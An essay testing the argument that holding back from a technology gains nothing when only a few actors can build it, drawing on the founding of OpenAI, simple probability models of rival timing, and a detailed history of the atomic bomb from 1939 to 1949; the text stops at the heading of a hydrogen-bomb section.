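# Does "someone else will build it" hold when only a few actors can build it?

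## The argument and how past cases can test it

The inevitability argument is the claim that a technology will arrive whatever one actor does, so that actor gains nothing by holding back. Governments have used it to defend weapons programmes, and companies use it to defend risky products. The argument is hard to answer when thousands of people could do the work. A chemist who declines to synthesise a new street drug changes almost nothing, because many other chemists can make it. But only a few actors can build some technologies. In the 1940s only a few states had the knowledge, money, people and equipment to build an atomic bomb, and today only a few firms can train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. When a technology has so few capable actors (states or firms that could build it within the period in question), one of them may account for a third or a half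 of all the effort that could produce it. Its decision to hold back, meaning not to develop or not to release something it could build, might then change whether or when the technology arrives. Past cases can help test whether holding back has this effect, because states and firms have faced this choice repeatedly since 1939.

### An email from 2015

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that contains most of the argument. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a post in the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the text from the court record. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote, "I think the answer is almost definitely not." If AI was "going to happen anyway", it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project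 for AI", after the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and guessed that it could attract many of the top fifty or so people in the field. He proposed that the technology belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, that staff earn startup-like pay if the project worked, and that the project support all regulation. Musk replied the same evening that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

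Google appears in the email because in 2014 it had bought DeepMind, then one of the most advanced AI companies. Musk (2025), in *Second Amended Complaint*, says he tried to stop the sale and failed, and that the purchase put Google at the front of the race. The complaint presents Altman's email as a pitch for Musk's money and connections. It is one side's account in a lawsuit that ended with the judge dismissing Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. But the two sides agree on the rival's role. OpenAI (2025), in its counterclaims against Musk, describes a July 2015 dinner at which Altman, Musk and others discussed whether a new project could become and stay competitive with DeepMind. They launched OpenAI that December.

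### The premises

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Someone else will build the technology.
2. They will build it about as soon.
3. The result will be no better in their hands, and may be worse.
4. So holding back gains nothing.

Altman states premise 1 outright in his email, and his preference for someone other than Google expresses premise 3. He only implies premise 2, with the word "first", so it is easy to overlook. If Google had needed another twenty-five years, premise 1 would still have been true, but not starting a competing lab might have given the world those twenty-five years. The value of that time depends on how people would have used it (safety research, a treaty, defences against misuse) and on what benefits they would have gone without. Going straight from premise 1 to the conclusion assumes, without argument, that the extra time would have been worth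 nothing.

The email also moves from a claim about humanity to a decision about one laboratory. Altman was deciding whether to add one more developer. It may well be true that nobody can stop everyone from developing AI, but that doesn't settle how one developer more or fewer would affect the timing.

Premise 3 requires a comparison between actors, and the person making it is usually one of them. Google's researchers could have said of OpenAI what Altman said of Google. If every capable actor thinks itself the safest and accepts the argument, they will all build, and premise 1 will come true partly because they believed it. Premise 3 is also in slight tension with the conclusion. If it matters a great deal who gets there first, then what one actor does matters, and the argument can't be purely fatalistic. Altman drew a stronger conclusion than number 4, proposing to build under a better structure.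 His version still depends on premises 1 and 2, because building first to preempt a rival makes sense only if the rival would otherwise build it.

The argument has another premise, usually unstated, that rivals' pace does not depend on what this actor does. OpenAI's founding gives some reason to doubt this. Altman and Musk started a laboratory because Google already had one, which makes OpenAI close to an induced rival, meaning one that builds, or builds sooner, because the first actor did. Musk later founded xAI, and OpenAI accuses him of setting out to build a direct competitor. Each founder could truthfully say that others were going to build AI anyway, but each also increased the number of actors building it.

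### Eventually and soon

Confidence in premise 1 often comes from the general view that people eventually make whatever technology is possible and useful. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a version of this view precise enough to examine, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that humanity will gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively cease. Bostrom argues that even if the direct path to a capability is neglected, researchers may reach it indirectly, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct path so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

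Bostrom does not treat the conjecture as certain. It would be false if some capability were physically possible but too difficult to reach even with endless effort. It would also be false if people could develop some technology but never did, even though science continued. Permanent restraint by everyone would be such a case, so the conjecture assumes that such cases do not occur and cannot be used as evidence against them.

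Even if we grant the conjecture, it supports premise 1 but not premise 2, because it concerns which capabilities humanity eventually attains. Bostrom allows that funding one line of research over another can bring some capabilities sooner. Earlier in the same essay, he observes that a traveller's position after one hour may be very hard to predict even though her arrival after five hours is not. Someone deciding whether to build a dangerous technology this decade needs to know about the near term, which corresponds to the traveller's first hour. Bostrom adds that the consequences of these capabilities may depend on the order in which they arrive, and that having a capability does not imply using it. A delay that lets a safeguard arrive before the danger could therefore change the outcome even if the conjecture is true.

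His reason for the conjecture also bears on small groups of capable actors. If general progress keeps making a route easier, the group grows, and something that only three states can build in one decade may be within reach of thirty a few decades later. If the first three hold back, they delay it for a limited time, which can still be long, depending on how fast the difficulty falls.

The conjecture does not explain what pushes anyone to build. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation in a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He cited an old saying against technological determinism, that technology only opens a door, and replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". In his account, many groups are free to ignore a new technology at first. Then one group gains an advantage by using it, and eventually the others come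 under pressure to adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

This supports premise 1 better than a trend alone, because it identifies a cause whose conditions can be checked. The advantage has to be real, and the other groups must have no easier way to cancel it. A state that can deter a new weapon with the weapons it already has is under little of this pressure. The mechanism also works more reliably over centuries among many competing societies than over ten years among three, because it depends on some societies losing to others, which takes time. Dafoe himself writes that the pressure arrives "eventually".

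A more serious problem for the inevitability argument is that its mechanism starts with a first group choosing to use the technology. If there are hundreds of groups, one surely will, and the rest follow. But when only two or three actors are capable, whether any of them will go first is what's in dispute, and the actor asking "why should I hold back?" may be the one whose choice puts pressure on the others. Read this way, Dafoe's account explains why rivals follow a leader much better than it explains why the leader had to use the technology.

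### What a small number of rivals changes

Some arithmetic makes the difference between few and many actors plain. The inputs below are invented, and only the comparisons matter.

Suppose one actor holds back and N rivals remain. Each builds the technology within some fixed period with probability p, and each one's success or failure is independent of the others', meaning that news about one would tell us nothing about the rest. One rival fails with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

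1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.3, the chance that someone else will build the technology is 51% with two rivals and 99.9% with twenty. A leader who would certainly have succeeded therefore has a 49% chance of preventing the technology for the whole period by holding back if there are two rivals, but only about a 0.08% chance (one in 1,250) if there are twenty. The rivals are equally able and keen in both cases, so the difference comes only from their number.

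Premise 2 is about time, so it needs a second formula. Give each rival a constant rate of success per year. At a rate of 0.2 a rival working alone takes five years on average, since the expected wait is one divided by the rate. When several rivals work independently their rates add up, and the expected wait for the first success among N of them is

1 / (0.2 × N) years.

That comes to 2.5 years for two rivals and three months for twenty. If the leader would otherwise have finished today, its holding back delays the technology by that long.

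So far the rivals have worked at the same pace whatever the leader did. Suppose instead that they slow down when the leader holds back, because their governments feel less threatened or because nobody has shown that the thing can work. If the two rivals' rates each fall from 0.2 to 0.05, the expected wait rises from 2.5 years to 10.

| Rivals left | Chance that at least one builds (p = 0.3) | Expected wait at a yearly rate of 0.2 | Expected wait at a yearly rate of 0.05 |
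|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 51% | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 83% | 1 year | 4 years |
| 20 | 99.9% | 3 months | 1 year |

The slower rate makes the average wait four times as long in every row, which adds seven and a half years with two rivals but only nine months with twenty. The actual wait could be much shorter or longer than the average. With two rivals, the chance that neither succeeds within five years is about 14% at the faster rate and about 61% at the slower rate.

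### When rivals are not independent

Both formulas assume that rivals succeed or fail independently, and real rivals seldom do. They often succeed or fail together because they face the same obstacle in physics, read the same journals, or depend on the same chokepoint, an input that the technology requires and very few suppliers can provide. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem is tractable. If it is, each rival succeeds with probability 0.6, and if it isn't, they all fail. Each rival still has a 0.3 chance of success overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 50% with twenty rivals, compared with 99.9% if they were independent, and 42% with two rivals, compared with 51%. A long list of rivals can therefore give much less assurance than its length suggests. Shared factors can also help rivals succeed together, as when a discovery published in an open journal reaches every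 laboratory at once and several then succeed within months of each other.

Rivals also respond to one another, which is a bigger problem for premise 2. When one actor succeeds, the others learn that the thing is possible and worth funding, even if the leader keeps every technical detail secret. Fear may also push them to move faster, and spies and departing employees may bring them technical details. Building therefore raises the rivals' rate above what it would be if the actor held back.

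Rivals can also respond to a firm's restraint by speeding up. A firm that stays out of a market leaves its customers to rivals, who may then find it easier to raise money and hire. Suppose that holding back doubles each of two rivals' rates from 0.2 to 0.4 a year. The expected wait drops from 30 months to 15, and the inevitability argument looks stronger than it did when we assumed rivals don't react. A general argument can't settle which response is stronger, and I doubt the answer is the same for weapons as for commercial products.

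The formulas also take each rival's decision as given, so they leave out a common rule that limits every capable actor at once. Two actors need only one agreement between them, but twenty form 190 pairs that could disagree. Altman's email mentioned in passing that the new project would support regulation. The inevitability argument is only about holding back alone, so even if it is sound, it does not rule out all the actors stopping together. Negotiating and checking such a rule may well be too hard in a given case, though.

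### The technologies that nobody remembers

The best-known past cases are a biased sample of how rivals behave. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, wrote in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people readily remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control, while technologies that were proposed but never built tend to become "obscure footnotes". So when people ask whether humanity ever leaves a powerful technology alone, nearly all the examples that come to mind are technologies that exist.

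This effect can be large. If states seriously considered forty dangerous technologies and built twenty, and historians today remember eighteen of those built and six of those dropped, then 75% of the twenty-four remembered cases ended in a built technology, although the true share was half. Nuclear weapons are a real example of this kind of contrast. Nine states have them now, but Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. His other examples include radiological "death dust" weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, which was never built. He suspects that his survey undercounts, since it can include only documented cases.

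Motives are also easy to misread. People looking back at an abandoned project tend to assume that it could never have worked and that the state would have raced to build it if it had seen a chance. They are sometimes right. Maas accepts that in some of his cases the people in charge thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that in others political instability or institutional infighting stopped the project. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". Those few provide most of the evidence against the inevitability argument, because in the others the actor may have given up nothing that it wanted.

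Studying abandoned technologies can overcorrect, because it also selects cases by how they ended. Maas's list has no matching count of the technologies that states considered and then built. Some entries also aren't useful examples of restraint. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity, so they weren't choosing not to build it. *No True Scotland* favours a permissive rule for admitting historical evidence, including evidence from premodern societies, and concludes that technology has more viable paths than people would naively assume. That may be true, but it is a claim about the variety of possible histories, and the essay itself raises the question of whether such cases tell us much about the modern era. Testing the inevitability argument requires narrower cases, in which an actor could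 build the technology, knew that it could, and had rivals or might have acquired some.

Even well-chosen cases cannot show how often holding back works, because they are not a random sample. But a single clear counterexample can refute the claim that a feasible and useful technology always gets built soon. A well-documented case can also show why a government started its programme, such as learning of another's, or why it stopped, such as getting from an alliance what it had wanted from the weapon. Maas stops short of optimism and warns that AI lacks several features that seem to have helped past restraint.

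### Five questions for a past case

To use a past case as a test of the premises, one has to establish five things about it.

1. Who could build the technology? This gives the largest value that N could have taken. It takes some care, because an actor with the science may have lacked the money or a chokepoint, and because hindsight makes the eventual builders look more capable than they were at the time.

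2. Who was actually trying? The inevitability argument counts everyone who could build as someone who will. If five states had the means and one had a programme, the effective number of rivals was much smaller than a list of capable states would suggest. What leaders believed about their rivals belongs here too, since a state may race against a programme that doesn't exist.

3. How long was the follower gap, the time between the first actor reaching the capability and the next one reaching it? A gap of a few months supports premise 2, and a gap of decades counts against it. The trouble is that the record shows the gap after the leader built, whereas the argument concerns the wait if the leader had held back. Take the two rivals above, working at a rate of 0.2 once the leader has succeeded and at 0.05 if it never tries. A historian would expect to observe a gap of about 2.5 years, and might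 conclude that holding back would have bought 2.5 years, when the true figure was 10. The error can also go the other way. Allies who shelter under the leader's weapon may drop their own programmes, and the long gap that results would say little about how fast they would have moved without that shelter. Where nobody ever followed, one has a period of single-actor control with no end date, and can say only that the gap was at least so long.

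4. Did the first builder induce the rest? The best evidence is a rival's decision, with a date, that its own officials explained by reference to the leader, or stolen designs that plainly saved it time. A rival that already had a full programme under way before the leader succeeded is evidence for the inevitability argument, at least for that rival. Many cases fall in between, with a small effort that became a crash programme when news arrived, and there the honest answer is a guess at how many years the news saved.

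5. Why did the others stop, or never start? Inability tells us nothing about willingness, and a state that stopped because it judged the technology useless has not resisted much temptation. The telling cases are those in which an actor had the means, saw the advantage and stopped anyway, whether from fear of the consequences, under pressure from an ally, or because a treaty bound its rivals as well. It matters, too, whether the stop lasted after the reason for it had gone, and whether it was real, since a secret programme looks from outside exactly like restraint.

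## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

In late 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, discovered nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. Within months, physicists in several countries saw that if each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, the chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Because the science was public and a European war was coming, this ought to be one of the best cases for the inevitability argument. Many of the scientists who built the bomb did so because they expected Germany to build one.

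### Four programmes, one of them large

In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, says that four governments made decisions about the atomic bomb during the war. Britain and the United States chose to build it, the Soviet Union set up a research project, and Germany in effect chose not to go ahead. Holloway warns against the idea that other countries took an interest only after the Americans had built the bomb.

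The rivals started from much the same knowledge. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms rather than tons of uranium highly enriched in uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily. Peierls had already published a paper on calculating critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. He recalled in his memoirs that he had wondered whether to publish it. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used that paper to arrive at a figure of ten kilograms in 1941. The British and Soviet efforts were therefore far from independent, since the same journal article helped both.

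The Birmingham calculation led the British government to set up the MAUD committee of six physicists. In July 1941 they reported that a bomb was possible with about twenty-five pounds of enriched uranium and would take roughly two to three years. Churchill approved the project on that basis. The Americans had run a small uranium committee since the autumn of 1939, and they saw the British report that summer. In October Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, briefed Roosevelt, who told him to go ahead and explore the possibility. Full-scale American work began only in late 1942. Yet by the summer of 1945 the United States had two industrial methods of enriching uranium, three industrial reactors and three bombs, as Wellerstein (2016) points out in *Solzhenitsyn and the Smyth Report*.

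No other programme came close.

| | First official work | Decision about a full programme | Largest wartime effort | Furthest point by August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 1939 (US), 1940 (Britain) | To build, 1941 | About 125,000 people and $2 billion | Bombs tested and used |
| Germany | April 1939 | Not to build, 1942 | About 1,000 people and perhaps 8 million Reichsmarks | Experimental reactors that never sustained a chain reaction |
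| Soviet Union | 1940 (commission), September 1942 (research project) | To build, August 1945 | About 1,000 people | Laboratory research, no reactor, very little uranium |
| Japan | 1941 | None | A few laboratories | Failed enrichment experiments |

At the usual exchange rate, the German sum was about a thousandth of the American one. The Japanese effort was smaller still. Yoshio Nishina's group in Tokyo tried to enrich uranium for the army but had not succeeded when an air raid wrecked the apparatus in April 1945. In 1943, a committee of physicists advising the navy had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but that even the United States would probably not build one during the war.

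### Germany's decision of 1942

Germany's nuclear programme started early. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of German and American reactor work, it grew out of a talk on fission at Göttingen in April 1939, the same month that two Hamburg chemists wrote to the War Office that nuclear physics could lead to very powerful explosives. That September, the army drafted leading physicists into the work, including the theorist Werner Heisenberg. But by October 1941 German forces were getting bogged down outside Moscow, and the project, whose results were still far off, had to compete for men and materials with weapons the army needed immediately.

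According to Klaus Gottstein's *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2016), Heisenberg advised that a bomb was possible but would need so much industrial spending over so many years that it was impracticable during the war. The physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected it to take three to four years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022). The government continued the research at a modest level and gave priority to Wernher von Braun's rockets.

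The German estimate was similar to MAUD's two to three years, but the two sides had different expectations of how long the war would last. Nobody in London or Washington in 1941 thought Germany would be beaten in two or three years, so a bomb finished in 1944 would still matter. The Germans thought theirs would come too late to affect the outcome. Two governments with similar technical advice therefore made opposite decisions, more because of how long they expected the war to last than because of the technology.

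How well Heisenberg understood the bomb is still disputed, and Holloway describes three readings. The writer Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg knew how little material a bomb needed and hid this. Others think he never realized it, and Peierls, once his assistant, said that Heisenberg was very bad at arithmetic. The third reading, between these two, is that he wasn't eager to build a bomb and so never made the effort to work out what it would take. When Speer asked in 1942 what resources the physicists wanted, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded they weren't serious. Gottstein, who is sympathetic to Heisenberg, writes that he refrained from calculating a precise critical mass and was relieved that he never had to choose between obeying an order to build the bomb and refusing it. If any of the three readings is right, the German government never gave up a usable bomb that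 it saw as within reach.

### What the Allies feared, and Rotblat's departure

Allied scientists knew little of this. German chemists had discovered fission, so it seemed reasonable to assume that German physicists were ahead in using it.

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years. After the discovery of fission, he urged other physicists to stop publishing on it. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that the researcher Katja Grace found his campaign had at best limited or ambiguous success, though it probably contributed to later censorship. In August 1939, Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Szilárd was now pressing a government to work on the technology he had tried to hold back, because he thought Hitler's scientists would not show the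 same restraint.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had moved to Liverpool, went through a similar change. At first he feared that someone would put the idea into practice, but "the thought that I would do it did not occur," he said, as quoted in The Independent. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he wrote that he then convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was for the Allies to have one and threaten to retaliate. He did not intend for anyone to drop the Allied bomb, even on Germany.

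Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He recalled that at a dinner there in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, but he says in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* that he stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut. The slowness of the American work reassured him, because if the Americans needed this long, the Germans were unlikely to be first. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

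Few scientists followed Rotblat. The reason colleagues most often gave him for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Others hoped that the bomb would end the war with Japan and save American lives. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all of these people were a minority with a social conscience, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide.

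This is one man's recollection forty years later, and the security chief had forbidden him to discuss his reasons with anyone once he had said he was leaving. Still, it is clear enough that many scientists started work mainly because of the German threat, and that almost none of them stopped when it disappeared. By then the project had other purposes, the war in the Pacific was not over, and most of the money had been spent.

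Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb, as one would expect when one physicist leaves a project that employs thousands. The American government was in a very different position. At Christmas 1944 nobody else had a working reactor, and the Soviet Union, the next most active rival, had about a thousand people on the problem. If Roosevelt had stopped then, premise 2 of the inevitability argument, that a rival would build the bomb about as soon, would have been false, because a rival would have taken years longer. American intelligence correctly concluded that Germany was well behind, according to a War on the Rocks review of Vince Houghton's *The Nuclear Spies*.

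### Was the Soviet Union an induced rival?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. Whether the American program led the Soviets to build a bomb depends on what they were doing before they had an American example, and on how much that example sped up their later work.

The Soviet Union had enough physicists. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that a RAND team studied papers published in 1939 and 1940 and concluded that Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced as any country's. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books in 1995, praised particular discoveries but thought the field was "not very strong" before the war and was held up by delays in news from the West. In 1940 the Soviet government set up a commission on the uranium problem, but work nearly stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941.

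Soviet intelligence obtained the MAUD report that autumn, but Moscow did not act on it. The country was fighting for survival, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. In April 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He had correctly inferred a secret project from the absence of nuclear physics papers in American journals. Szilárd had wanted physicists to stop publishing so that rivals would learn nothing. It is unclear whether Flerov's letter made a difference. Stalin signed an order for research in September 1942, partly because of reports about German work, and Igor Kurchatov took charge.

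The Soviet project grew slowly. In May 1945, three months before Hiroshima, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. This request is the best available evidence of Soviet intentions before the bomb was used. Kurchatov had already read much of the intelligence from spies by then, so the request also shows that stolen secrets alone had not made the project urgent.

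On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin created a special committee to run a crash programme. He told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like," according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book. Officials called the bomb "Problem Number One", even though the country had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. Holloway cites official figures for 1951 that put the workforce at more than 600,000, including about 200,000 people mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

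Hiroshima proved that a bomb was feasible, but mainly to the Soviet politicians. Kurchatov had written in 1942, after reading the stolen MAUD report, that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. A KGB officer later explained that Beria had suspected the enemy of trying to lure the Soviet Union into spending hugely on "work which had no future". The bombing made the stolen reports believable to the men who controlled the money, and showed them what the weapon could do to a city.

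#### What the spies and the Smyth Report supplied

The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. A reactor can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, a second bomb material, but some of the plutonium splits spontaneously, which would spoil a simple design. The Soviets had no plutonium to measure and did not know this. Fuchs told them about the problem and described the American solution, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. In June 1945 he gave them a detailed description of the bomb. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Khariton's team still checked everything, since Fuchs might have been wrong or planted.

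The American government published some of the information itself in the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project released on 12 August 1945. Groves let the report describe in broad terms which methods of producing bomb material had worked, but withheld details. Critics at the time objected that he had protected the wrong information, because someone who knows which method works can find the details along the way. The Soviets soon had a Russian translation. The translators noticed that the second edition omitted a sentence from the first about a "poisoning" effect, and so learned that the Americans regretted printing it.

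#### How many years the Soviets saved

According to Carnegie Quarterly, the best estimate is that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which means that spying saved two or three years. The historian Richard Rhodes estimated that the material Kurchatov read in 1943 saved two years. Alexei Kojevnikov, another historian, thinks the main benefit was that Khariton could skip dangerous experiments to find the critical mass. None of these sources credits the spies with most of the work, and the later Soviet hydrogen bomb is further evidence that the physicists could manage without spies.

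A shortage of uranium also limited what the Soviets could do with secrets, but only until a determined search turned up more. In August 1945 they did not know where they would get their uranium. Groves had tried to restrict access to ore, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled some 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. American troops had removed about a thousand tons of uranium oxide from the future Soviet zone of Germany. But Khariton found a hundred tons that they had missed, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year on the first experimental reactor, and in 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, on the German side of the Czech border. Uranium supply from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe rose from about 110 tonnes in 1946 to over 2,000 in 1950.

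Peierls notes that the Soviet crash programme took four years, about as long as he reckons the Manhattan Project took to reach its first test. The Soviets had a great deal of help, but they were working in a ruined country with far less industry. Kurchatov had promised a bomb by 1947, so he missed his own deadline. The Americans had expected to have longer and failed to predict the test.

The estimate of 1951 or 1952 is for a Soviet bomb built without espionage but still after Hiroshima. It leaves out what matters most here, which is how fast the Soviets would have moved if the Americans had never built a bomb. Nobody can estimate that with confidence, but the growth from a request for 400 people to a workforce of hundreds of thousands suggests that the American example, and the fear it caused, sped up the Soviet program more than the stolen design did.

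### Four years of American monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb. If being first gives an actor the power to shape what happens next, we should see evidence of it in this period.

The American monopoly was militarily weak. Carnegie Quarterly gives the stockpile as nine weapons in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948, and Fuchs had let the Soviets know how few there were. Some people in the West called the bomb a "master card" in bargaining over Eastern Europe, but nobody worked out how to use it that way. Stalin did not expect war soon, but he feared that the United States would use the bomb to dictate the postwar settlement, so he told his diplomats to be unyielding and show that threats did not work. He blockaded Berlin in 1948, when only the Americans had the bomb. Holloway thinks this toughness broke the wartime alliance sooner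 than Stalin intended and helped persuade the Western powers to form NATO.

Because the United States had a monopoly, it could offer to give up the bomb in return for a common rule, which a race would probably have prevented. In July 1945 Szilárd petitioned, with some seventy signatures, against using the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. After the government ignored him, many scientists organised. According to Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash*, their new federation campaigned for international control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan at the United Nations for an international body that would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activity. No state could veto its decisions.

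Explanations for the plan's failure differ over how much the Americans could have done to prevent it. In Hatz's summary, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, while Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. That fear had some basis, since the Soviets would have had to stop before they had a bomb, while the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working and would never have lost their knowledge. On these accounts, a fairer or earlier offer might have had a chance. Peierls, following Holloway, thinks Stalin would have refused even a plan that preserved his veto.

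The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Americans to approach Stalin before using the bomb, and an official advisory committee eventually recommended telling Stalin about it. At Potsdam in July 1945, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. The American and Soviet governments had no substantive discussion about the bomb between Hiroshima and the opening of the UN talks. Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr's view but ended unconvinced. He thinks candour might have eased some of the mistrust, but that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb regardless.

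It is hard to generalise from this case, because the only offer made from a monopoly was made to Stalin. But four years as the only country with the bomb brought the United States little bargaining power and no agreement, and it left much of the first year unused.

### Was the race with Germany a mistake?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, drew a harsh lesson from this history in 2022. In his account the scientists who pressed for the bomb believed that they were racing Hitler, and they were wrong. Germany had decided against a serious programme in June 1942, and Japan and the Soviet Union had none during the war. The Manhattan Project therefore deterred nobody. Its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by about a decade, because the United States would probably not have made such an effort without the scientists' advocacy, and would have struggled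 to justify it in peacetime. (He makes a parallel case about the American fear of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s.)

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists version puts the cost at 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944 and adds that the Soviets could not have stolen American secrets and built their own bomb so quickly if the United States had not rushed to build one. Belfield also speculates that international control might have had better prospects if the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death.

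In their defense, the scientists had to act on what they knew. Suppose that a German monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been fifty times as bad as getting the weapons some years early, and that an Allied bomb would have prevented it. Then building was the better choice if the chance of a German bomb was above one in fifty. In 1942 no informed physicist could have put the chance that low. Belfield largely accepts this, and the Bulletin article calls the scientists "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942, given the limited intelligence available to them.

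So he would have better grounds to complain that the Allies did not know more by 1943, when good information about Germany would have been very useful, and that the work continued once they had that information. By the end of 1944 the chance of a German bomb was close to zero, and the reasoning that had justified starting the work no longer justified continuing it. Someone could still defend continuing because of the war with Japan or future relations with Stalin, but those are different arguments, and few of the scientists had joined for those reasons.

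Historians also give reasons to doubt several of his particulars.

Sources differ on the date of the German decision. Belfield dates Hitler's decision to June 1942, but according to the biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, Heisenberg's meeting with Speer that month only confirmed an earlier decision to give nuclear research a low profile. The earlier date, if anything, supports Belfield's argument, because it means the race was illusory for longer.

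His claim about what started the American programme is weaker. He credits mainly the scientists' advocacy, beginning with Einstein's letter of August 1939. That letter led to a small committee, but the push towards a full programme came two years later and owed much to the MAUD report, which had already persuaded the British to build. Fear of Germany also motivated MAUD, so the scientists still matter, but the United States would probably have received the same report from London without Szilárd and Einstein.

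Belfield also writes that the Soviets caught up in four years only because of immense espionage, but on Holloway's figures they would have needed six or seven years without it. Their wartime programme was small, but it was growing and had capable people, so it is an exaggeration to say that they had no serious programme.

Less importantly, accounts differ on why Rotblat kept quiet about his reasons for leaving the Manhattan Project. Belfield quotes Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear planner, as saying that Rotblat was threatened with deportation. By Rotblat's own account, the security chief produced a dossier accusing him of spying, conceded that it was worthless, and still insisted on his silence.

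It seems very likely that the bomb would have come several years later if the Americans had not rushed to build it. Nobody else had a working reactor in 1945, and the Soviets, even with all the help described above and the resources of a crash programme, did not start an experimental one until December 1946. A ten-year delay would also have required Britain not to carry on, the Cold War not to prompt an American programme in the late 1940s, and Stalin to keep his project at laboratory scale. Each is possible, but all three would have had to happen, so ten years is a guess and probably too high.

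### The case questions

During the war, only the United States could build an atomic bomb without diverting resources its armies needed. Britain had the physics and had decided to build one, but could hardly have built the factories while fighting. Germany had physicists and industry, but thought it could not spare the industry. The Soviet Union became capable of building a bomb after the war, and Japan never was.

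Only one programme was trying to build a bomb at industrial scale, but an observer who counted physics departments in 1942 would have seen four or five rivals. Allied scientists counted in roughly this way.

The follower gap was 49 months, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Without spies, it would have been about six or seven years. If the Americans had held back, the wait would have been even longer, but nobody knows by how much.

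**Did the first builder induce the rest?** It did not create the Soviet programme, which dated from 1942, but it turned a minor research project into the state's first priority within two weeks. Stalin might well have wanted a bomb eventually. The timing was largely an American effect, and on timing the inevitability argument does badly here. (States that went nuclear later had several bombs to react to, so their motives are harder to separate.)

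Germany and Japan did not build a bomb because they judged that it would come too late for the war they were in. Their decisions show that a capable rival may not build a weapon, but not that a government will give up one it believes it can have in time. The clearest act of conscience was Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project, which he could not have stopped.

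## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1968

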